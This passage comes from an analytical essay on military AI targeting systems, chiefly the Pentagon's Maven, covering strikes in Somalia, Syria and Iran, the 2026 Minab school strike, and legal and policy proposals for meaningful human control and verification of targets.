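Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more. Looser rules would tend to produce more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI.

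Maven could even have saved lives without this showing in the counts. If the new rules alone would have raised deaths per strike to 0.60, and Maven brought the rate down to 0.52, it would have prevented about 13 deaths, but the table would look the same as if Maven had caused the whole rise. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven. Shabibi concedes that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible" without such disclosure, and also says there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This fairly answers officials who claim it did, but the counts are not evidence that Maven made targeting less accurate either.

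The number of deaths is disputed. In 2020, The Intercept reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The minimums for the four years around Maven's arrival add up to 104, more than the low end of that range, so the comparison probably includes some incidents that Airwars attributes to American forces with less confidence.

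The first Maven models did badly in unfamiliar terrain, where their accuracy was at times below 10 per cent, according to Manson's book. That figure may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. Bot Mutiny quotes Manson's comment that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". If so, the military tried out immature software where it expected mistakes to do it less harm.

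### The vehicle at Barisha

One strike in which Maven's contribution is known took place near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the version of the investigation that Airwars published, describes how two friends were driving Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, home from their day's work at an olive press. About 300 metres away, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State.

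Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and partly lost the use of his left hand. The military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

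Maven did better than people at detection here, because there was a vehicle on the road. But during a raid, a car full of labourers looks much the same from the air as a car full of reinforcements. If Barakat's account is right, his friends would probably have survived had the software failed to detect their vehicle.

A commander could have used the same detection to protect the people in the vehicle, by having someone look more closely at the car or warn the driver to stop. Whether the alert protected or endangered them depended on what the force assumed about traffic near the compound.

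### The pace of strikes in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and 13,000 within a month. That is one every 86 seconds on the first day and about 400 a day after that. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the number of American strikes at 13,500 and says Maven supported almost all of them.

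These targets came from Central Command's list of potential Iranian targets, which staff have built up over decades. Software made it much quicker to turn that list into an attack plan. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

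A high rate of strikes does not by itself mean that staff checked the targets carelessly, because they could have spent months examining every entry on the list beforehand. The danger in a fast campaign is that a wrong entry stays on the list until the day of the attack, when nobody has time to check it again.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, in the southern city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) describes the morning of the attack from video, satellite images and interviews. It was Saturday, a school day in Iran. After bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40, the teachers decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. Many children were still waiting when the missiles struck.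 Airwars cites an Iranian report that puts the first missile at 11:20, with a second shortly after.

The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families, most of them from Iran's Baluch minority.

Estimates of the death toll have changed as investigators identified more victims. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports the hospital's first count and Iranian state media's figure. The ambassador's figure comes from The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data*, and the prosecutor's comes from Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026).

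| Who counted | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, on the day | At least 108, probably an undercount |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150, all described as students |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | 157 to 168, including 123 named children |
| Iranian state media | 168 |

The figure of 157 is the best supported, because Airwars identified each of those victims by name. All the children were 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 staff and five parents, each of whom lost at least one child. The true death toll may be higher, since the explosions left many remains unrecognisable. Airwars estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

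Iran blamed the United States, while Trump suggested that Iran itself had hit the school. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had provisionally found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Two sources confirmed this to The Washington Post, whose article also appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The American government has not formally accepted responsibility.

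### A record that nobody corrected

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images from 2013 show roads linking it to other parts of the site, according to a Times article carried by TribLive. By September 2016 a barrier separated it from the base. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

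American databases kept listing the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed that it had changed and noted this in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting in the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry.

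The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The problem extends beyond Iran. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also passes on a report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the images dated from about 2019, after the playground had appeared, so their age would not fully explain the error. Someone would also have had to mistake the school in them for part of a naval base, perhaps because the database listed it that way.

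Optional vetting by intelligence agencies or a final review could have caught the mistake. It is unclear whether anyone requested the vetting for Minab, although a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people normally review such targets again 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, pixel by pixel. Reviewers who saw only the file and a single image would have had little reason to ask for this comparison.

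The error at Minab was about what a building was, not people's behaviour, so it is poor evidence about whether software can tell a fighter from a civilian in a crowd. It is much more like the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which also began with an address that nobody had updated. Identifying the building should have been far easier than judging what a person in a crowd intends, because it had been a school for years and anyone with an internet connection could have found it.

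### Human error or too much trust in software

In the first weeks after the strike, many critics suspected AI. Albergotti rejected this on 18 March, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In his account, the people who compile target lists failed to notice changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or did not record it. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because it can process far more information and even an internet search would have found the school. He also reports that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on its lists.

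In September, Bloomberg reported that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's review, staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some people at Central Command relied too much on the software. In particular, some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, although Torpey notes that it is not clear why.

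Palantir told Bloomberg that there was no evidence its software had failed, and that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Two people who know its Pentagon contracts said the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

In both accounts, people put the wrong label in the database and failed to correct it, so the accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Bloomberg's sources are the better guide to Maven's part because they had worked on the review and spoke six months later, but they were anonymous and outsiders cannot compare their statements with the report. They mainly add that some staff believed the software was running a check that it was not. People in the prescribing experiments likewise missed errors that the software did not flag. Even if Maven worked as designed, as Palantir says, its users could have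 checked less because they had it.

Albergotti is also right that AI could have found the school, but only if someone had set it up to look for one. Maven already had the site as a candidate and still recommended it. Ranking targets by military value adds no information about what a building is, though being on a recommended list may have made the entry look more thoroughly checked than it was.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's report does not contradict him. But a person who approves a target based on a false description does not correct the description. Jack Shanahan, Maven's first director, has in effect made this point. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command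 that fails to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism.

### Speed and missing staff

Others put more weight on the pace of the campaign. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and Bloomberg's sources said that the rate of strikes left less time for further confirmation. In a fast campaign, a force also acts on more of the errors in its target database. Suppose that one target record in 500 describes a site that has become civilian. A force that attacks 50 targets will probably hit no such sites, but one that attacks 1,000 will hit about two on average, and one that attacks 13,000 will hit about 26. A slower campaign might not have attacked a base in Minab on its first day.

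Speed is at most a partial explanation, because the record had been wrong for about nine years and several unhurried reviews had missed it. More time helps only if someone uses it to consult a new source, which in this case could have been a web search or a current map. At ten minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets this way would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working one eight-hour shift. The American military could easily have spared that many people, even with a war about to start.

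The people most likely to have made such a check had mostly gone. In 2022 the Pentagon launched a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for real-time mapping of where civilians were. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Torpey reports that teams working on civilian harm across the department shrank by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Assuming ten minutes per target, ten people could have looked up all 1,000 targets in about two working days, while one person would have needed four weeks.

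The cuts also affected the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date, and that the center had to stop updating it when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reduced the center's size. Nobody has shown that the update would have covered this school in time. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties, but some of them may have helped to build it.

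The Pentagon has meanwhile scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up some of this work, according to Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. An assistant could help a full team cover more sites, but Central Command has only one person left to follow up its results.

### The UN findings and the unpublished inquiry

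In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond mere negligence". In its view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and were reckless about it. EconoTimes describes the crime as "making a civilian object the object of an attack", but the longer quotations in Torpey and Shalev both refer to an indiscriminate attack.

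The finding of recklessness goes further than the Pentagon leaks, which describe a series of preventable failures. It depends on what the strike's planners knew. They could not see one analyst's note, and target developers reportedly did not know that the building was a school. But the planners may well have known that their databases and no-strike list were unreliable, which is a reason to check a site before destroying it. The mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, so it reached its conclusion without the American records. It also examined Iran's conduct and accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

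The Pentagon's inquiry could settle several of these points, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, Reuters reported that members of Congress had demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, CNN found that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the main report had been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November.

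After the Kabul drone strike of 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details of its operation in less than a month.

### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. According to *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of another Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened the rules for refreshing a planned target before anyone authorises a strike.

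These changes give some support to the view that AI can protect civilians. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. Software is also much better suited to these checks than to judging whether a man in a crowd is a fighter, since comparing a record with a current map or a school's website requires no guess about anyone's intentions.

Such a tool could also save analysts much time. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 planned targets have become civilian sites, and that the software flags eight of them along with 5 per cent of the other 990. Analysts would have about 58 sites to examine. At two hours each, that would take 116 hours, compared with 2,000 for the whole list. However, the software would miss two civilian sites, which would stay on the target list, and analysts might trust them more because they had passed the check. To guard against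 this, a force could examine a random sample of the unflagged targets as carefully as the flagged ones.

Central Command has not published how many real errors the new functions catch or miss. If the functions rely on language models, they could also introduce errors. Torpey describes a separate case in which a chatbot used by a special operations analyst wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. In Minab, by contrast, the false information was in the database before the software used it.

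Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. An analyst who confirms that a target is now a school has to make sure someone changes the original record, or the site could reappear as a candidate in the next plan. The analyst who noticed the change at Minab in 2019 had no effect on the strike because the note never reached the original record.

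## Legal and policy proposals for human control

Most proposals for governing military AI start by requiring a human role, but they differ in what they expect that person to do. Only some versions would have a good chance of catching a misidentification. If Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, human involvement did not prevent the children's deaths. In Gaza, an officer who reviewed names from Lavender said he spent 20 seconds on each.

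### Approving, verifying and setting limits

Official wording on human control gives little guidance. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares several examples. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while the American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British defence ministry also speaks of "meaningful human control", which it wants to achieve through human involvement suited to the context. None of these phrases specifies what a person must look at or for how long. If an officer checks only that a target is male, that involves some judgement, but the wording doesn't settle whether it is appropriate, so someone else has to decide.

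In the simplest arrangement, a person sees the software's recommendation and approves or rejects it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this person can become a "passive approver" who relies on the software for assessments that humans are legally expected to make. In some systems, a supervisor "on the loop" does even less, watching the system act and stopping it if they notice a mistake in time.

A stricter arrangement requires the reviewer to verify the target against sources the software has not used. Institutional control starts before this review, when a command decides what the software may be used for, what score triggers a flag, how many targets its staff may process in a day and who audits the results.

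The table applies these arrangements to errors from the earlier cases. Its entries are judgements based on how those errors arose, because no public experiment appears to have compared the arrangements on real targets.

| Error | Person who approves | Person who verifies independently | Institution that sets limits and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fighter gave his phone to his brother | Would probably miss it | Could find out who now answers the phone | Could forbid attacks based on phone data alone |
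| A database lists a school as a military site | Would probably miss it | Could find the school on a current map | Could block any entry that nobody has checked recently |
| Analysts mistake a man's errands for an attack plan | Might share their suspicion | Could discover where he works, but might explain it away | Could assign someone to argue that he is innocent |
| The software does not detect a family | Would have no alert to review | Might see them with another sensor | Could require a search for bystanders before every strike |
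| The system does much worse in a new city | Would see one flag at a time | Could reject some of the errors | Could notice the pattern and suspend the system |

Verification is the best of these at correcting a particular mistake, but it takes time, and the verifier may not have another source. Institutional control is better at finding recurring errors, but it can also make things worse. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, the army itself dropped the requirement to examine the evidence behind each name.

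An institution that audits its targets also has to check enough of them. Suppose auditors recheck a random sample of approved targets with fresh evidence and recognise every error in it. If 10 per cent of approvals are wrong, a sample of 50 has only a 0.5 per cent chance of containing no errors. If 2 per cent are wrong, that chance rises to 36 per cent, so finding no errors would be weak evidence that the list is sound. A sample of 150 would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent.

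### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which would bind both countries. He asks whether the duty applies only to the final decision or also to the earlier choices that determine how often the software is wrong.

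Wolf divides the process into stages. Lawyers and commanders decide which groups the force may attack. The force then chooses how to recognise members of these groups, such as by using soldiers at a checkpoint or software that searches records, and which features count as signs of membership. Next, software and reviewers classify each person. Finally, the force has to find the person and confirm their identity.

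A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, so Wolf concludes that the duty applies at every stage. In his example, a force carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high up that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. If the duty covered only the first decision, that order could be lawful even though it makes the earlier care useless. By the same reasoning, a conscientious reviewer at the end does not excuse a force that trained its software on a careless definition of a Hamas operative.

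Software that scores people from records also separates classifying a person from locating him. A soldier who sees an enemy in uniform does both at once, whereas a system such as Lavender produces a name, and the force has to find that person later. If 90 per cent of the names belong to fighters, the tracking system locates the right person 90 per cent of the time, and the two kinds of error are independent, only 81 per cent of the alerts will correctly lead to a fighter. Checking the list alone would miss the tracking errors.

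On Wolf's reading, a precaution is "feasible", and therefore required, when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, extra staff or fighters who escape. A precaution can be physically possible without being feasible. He considers a measure that would halve the number of civilians among the proposed targets. For every 200 proposed targets, it would spare 20 people if two in every ten are civilians, but one person if only one in 100 is. The same delay might therefore be justified in the first case and not in the second.

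The number of civilians a measure would spare also depends on the size of the campaign. If a system with the lower error rate proposed 10,000 targets, about 100 would be civilians, and the measure would spare 50 of them. A commander who looked only at the error rate could easily dismiss a measure that would save many lives.

Nobody can weigh burdens and benefits in this way until the force knows how often its system is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring the error rate as a precaution in its own right. This is probably the most useful part of his argument for policy, because a force that has never measured its errors can't credibly say that reducing them would be too burdensome. But Wolf leaves the weighing to the force that wants to carry out the attack, and outsiders rarely see its figures.

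The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is stricter about doubt. Its 1987 commentary on the protocol says that commanders who have even slight doubt about a target must ask for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. A score of 80 out of 100 leaves considerable doubt, whatever threshold the force has chosen. The ICRC wants decision-support software to support human judgement without replacing it, but does not ask states to ban it. By contrast, it has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people.

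### What speed does to legal judgement

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, challenge the belief that these systems are harmless because they only assist. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice, they argue that software now helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They also argue that speed, cognitive bias and system error can distort oversight.

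In the case of the white pickup, a legal adviser who receives the file has to ask where the claim about the militia commander came from, whether anything contradicts it, and whether analysts could learn more before the truck leaves. Software can assemble the file in minutes, but asking the informant a second question takes as long as it always did. If commanders expect more targets because the files arrive faster, the adviser will have less time for such questions.

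The law lets a force consider the risks of delay when deciding which checks are feasible. Those risks vary greatly between targets. A truck carrying rockets towards a city may be out of reach in ten minutes, whereas a building that has been in a database for a decade will usually still be there tomorrow. A force might argue that its own tempo made further checks unfeasible, but a commander who chooses to strike 1,000 fixed targets on the first day has created most of the time pressure himself. Surprise may be a good military reason for doing so, but staff could have checked the sites beforehand.

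Speed can also protect people. In Kabul, signs of a child were visible two minutes before the launch, and faster analysis might have stopped the missile. Dorsey and Bo also rely on contested accounts of Israeli practice. Their argument is more convincing as an explanation of how oversight can fail than as proof that it always does.

### Practical safeguards

Many of the proposed safeguards would turn a general duty into specific orders. In a 2025 paper on military decision-making, Emelia Probasco and colleagues at CSET call for a clear operational scope for each system. For a targeting platform, the scope could allow staff to find vehicles in drone video but not to infer who is driving them. It could also limit where and among which populations staff may use the system. If the permission covered only the software, a force could move it from an almost empty combat zone to a crowded city, where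 far more of its flags would be wrong.

Testing the system where it is used would reveal some of these changes. The main obstacle is the lack of people whose status is independently known, but a force could at least run the system on known civilians. If it flagged 20 of 2,000 nurses, teachers and aid workers in the city, its false positive rate for that group would be 1 per cent. The rate might be higher for taxi drivers or displaced families, whose records look more suspicious. The force would have to protect the list of names, and the test would not show how many fighters the system misses.

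Recording disagreements between reviewers and the software would take comparatively little effort. A useful log would contain the software's classification, the reviewer's, the reason for any difference and the sources the reviewer consulted. If reviewers rejected 5 per cent of flags in the first week and 25 per cent by the third, either the system or the city would probably have changed, and someone should find out which before the strikes continue. An unchanged rejection rate would be less informative, because tired reviewers might have stopped checking the flags.

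Minimum review times would make it harder for a force to rush its staff. At 30 minutes per target, one analyst could review at most 16 in an eight-hour shift, compared with the dozens a day that B. described in Gaza. A time limit would work better alongside a requirement to consult at least one independent source, because an analyst could otherwise spend the 30 minutes rereading the same wrong record. Forces would want exceptions for imminent threats, and they would need to define these narrowly, since the team in Kabul also believed it was facing an imminent threat.

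For fixed sites, the simplest safeguard may be to stop the software from recommending any building as a target unless someone has confirmed within the past year that it is still military. This rule would have required staff to look at the Minab school again, although an earlier review had failed to correct the record. Staff should keep sites on no-strike lists, however old the entries, until they have positive evidence that a site has changed, because removing an old entry for a hospital could expose its patients to attack.

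Reviews after strikes can correct both the database and the training labels if the reviewers did not take part in the attack. Attacks that a reviewer stops at the last moment deserve the same attention, because the person whom the software flagged is still alive and the force has a much better chance of finding out who he is.

### The objection that human approval is symbolic

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight. He argued that the requirement then does harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting responsibility from the agency that adopted it to the employee who uses it.

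Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system he had little control over. In a targeting cell, this could be an analyst who approves a wrong name after 20 seconds, though other people chose the threshold, wrote the software and decided how many names he had to review.

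The experiments on machine advice partly support Green, but the West Point results suggest that training or selection may help, and he examined civilian government policies. Military practice also differs somewhat from Elish's account, since the Pentagon disciplined nobody after the Kabul strike. The final approver may take the blame in public debate without anyone facing consequences.

Despite this criticism, forces should keep the reviewer. A poor reviewer still stops some wrong attacks, and without one, a decision-support system connected to a weapon would become an autonomous weapon. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using it and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. To apply this to military systems, a force could place known errors among the targets that analysts review. If they caught only two out of 20, the force could not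 count their approval as a serious safeguard, and it would have to change the system or use it for something less dangerous.

### The case for protective AI

The duty to verify can also favour AI. Wolf treats the choice of method as a precaution. If analysts working alone made fewer mistakes than analysts with software, the force might have to accept the slower method. By the same reasoning, if tests where the software would be used showed that it halved the number of civilians whom analysts approved as targets, with little military disadvantage, a force that already had it could find it hard to justify not using it.

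Larry Lewis's proposals for detecting bystanders and collecting evidence of innocence fit this argument well, because the software does not have to judge who is a fighter. The same is true of the checks for outdated records that Central Command added after Minab. A false alarm about a school takes up an analyst's time and may mean losing the chance to hit a real target, while failing to identify a school can lead to more than a hundred deaths. Forces could therefore set a low threshold for such alerts. They could also require someone to resolve each alert before an attack, and forbid staff to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that no civilians are present.

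Policymakers do not always act on the promise that AI can reduce harm to civilians. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June 2026, stated that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". However, its published orders are mainly about faster adoption, secure supply, testing and training. None requires a tool that protects civilians or a measure of how many civilians a system misidentifies. Its accountability section deals with free speech, surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans.

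### Current rules and their coverage

The law of war applies whatever tools a force uses, but most of the newer rules focus on weapons.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Binding law | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon, which is under orders to update it | Mainly when the software is part of a weapon |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Voluntary | Yes |
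| US Senate committee's defence bill | A draft in summer 2026 | Partly, depending on the final definitions |
| Planned UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks over the next two years, legal force undecided | Probably not |

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, weapons must allow people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force and must have performed well under realistic conditions. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, writes in a letter to Hegseth that the required procedures limit where forces use these weapons and ensure there is a way to stop them.

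The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. These include weapons whose own software finds possible targets and shows them to the operator. A platform such as the Maven Smart System, which is not itself a weapon, seems to fall largely outside the directive. The boundary is unsettled, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A wider definition would not be enough. Blanchard and Bruun point out that autonomous weapons operate only when a force carries out an attack, whereas decision-support systems also contribute to earlier phases, such as drawing up target lists. If a false record is created in those phases and everyone believes it, the ability to stop a missile will not correct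 it.

President Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public. The order put the directive, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* calls "relatively obscure", at the centre of an argument in Washington. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' recommendations, and which staff were responsible for reducing the risk these systems pose to civilians.

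Other parts of the memorandum may matter more for misidentification. The White House ordered a separate policy on the use of AI in national security systems, which could cover platforms like Maven. It also rescinded a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its "associated guidance". That guidance appears to include a framework that barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties or identify non-combatants before a strike unless it was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff. The framework was one of the few American rules aimed directly at software that advises on targets.

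Congress may restore some safeguards. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The targeting records would particularly help anyone investigating a misidentification. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that would oversee the tests. The House version of the bill was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

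The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which the State Department published in November 2023, explicitly covers decision-support systems. More than 50 states have endorsed it. They commit to defining each system's uses, testing it for those uses, keeping methods auditable and training users to resist automation bias. These commitments closely match the practical safeguards, but they are voluntary, and the declaration created no body to check whether states keep them.

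States agreed at the United Nations on 21 November 2026 to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Lavender would probably fall outside any resulting treaty because an officer reportedly had to approve each name, even if he approved almost every one.

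Blanchard and Bruun set out three ways for governments to deal with this gap: add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or rely on existing law and general efforts on military AI. They think the similarities and differences between the two technologies could justify any of these, and recommend that states at least consider a separate process. Adding another subject to the UN talks could slow them further, because all 128 parties to the weapons convention have to agree. A separate process could concentrate on error rates, outdated records and review times. But it would need the support of the states that use these systems, and the United States and Israel have just opposed binding rules for weapons that attack without human approval.
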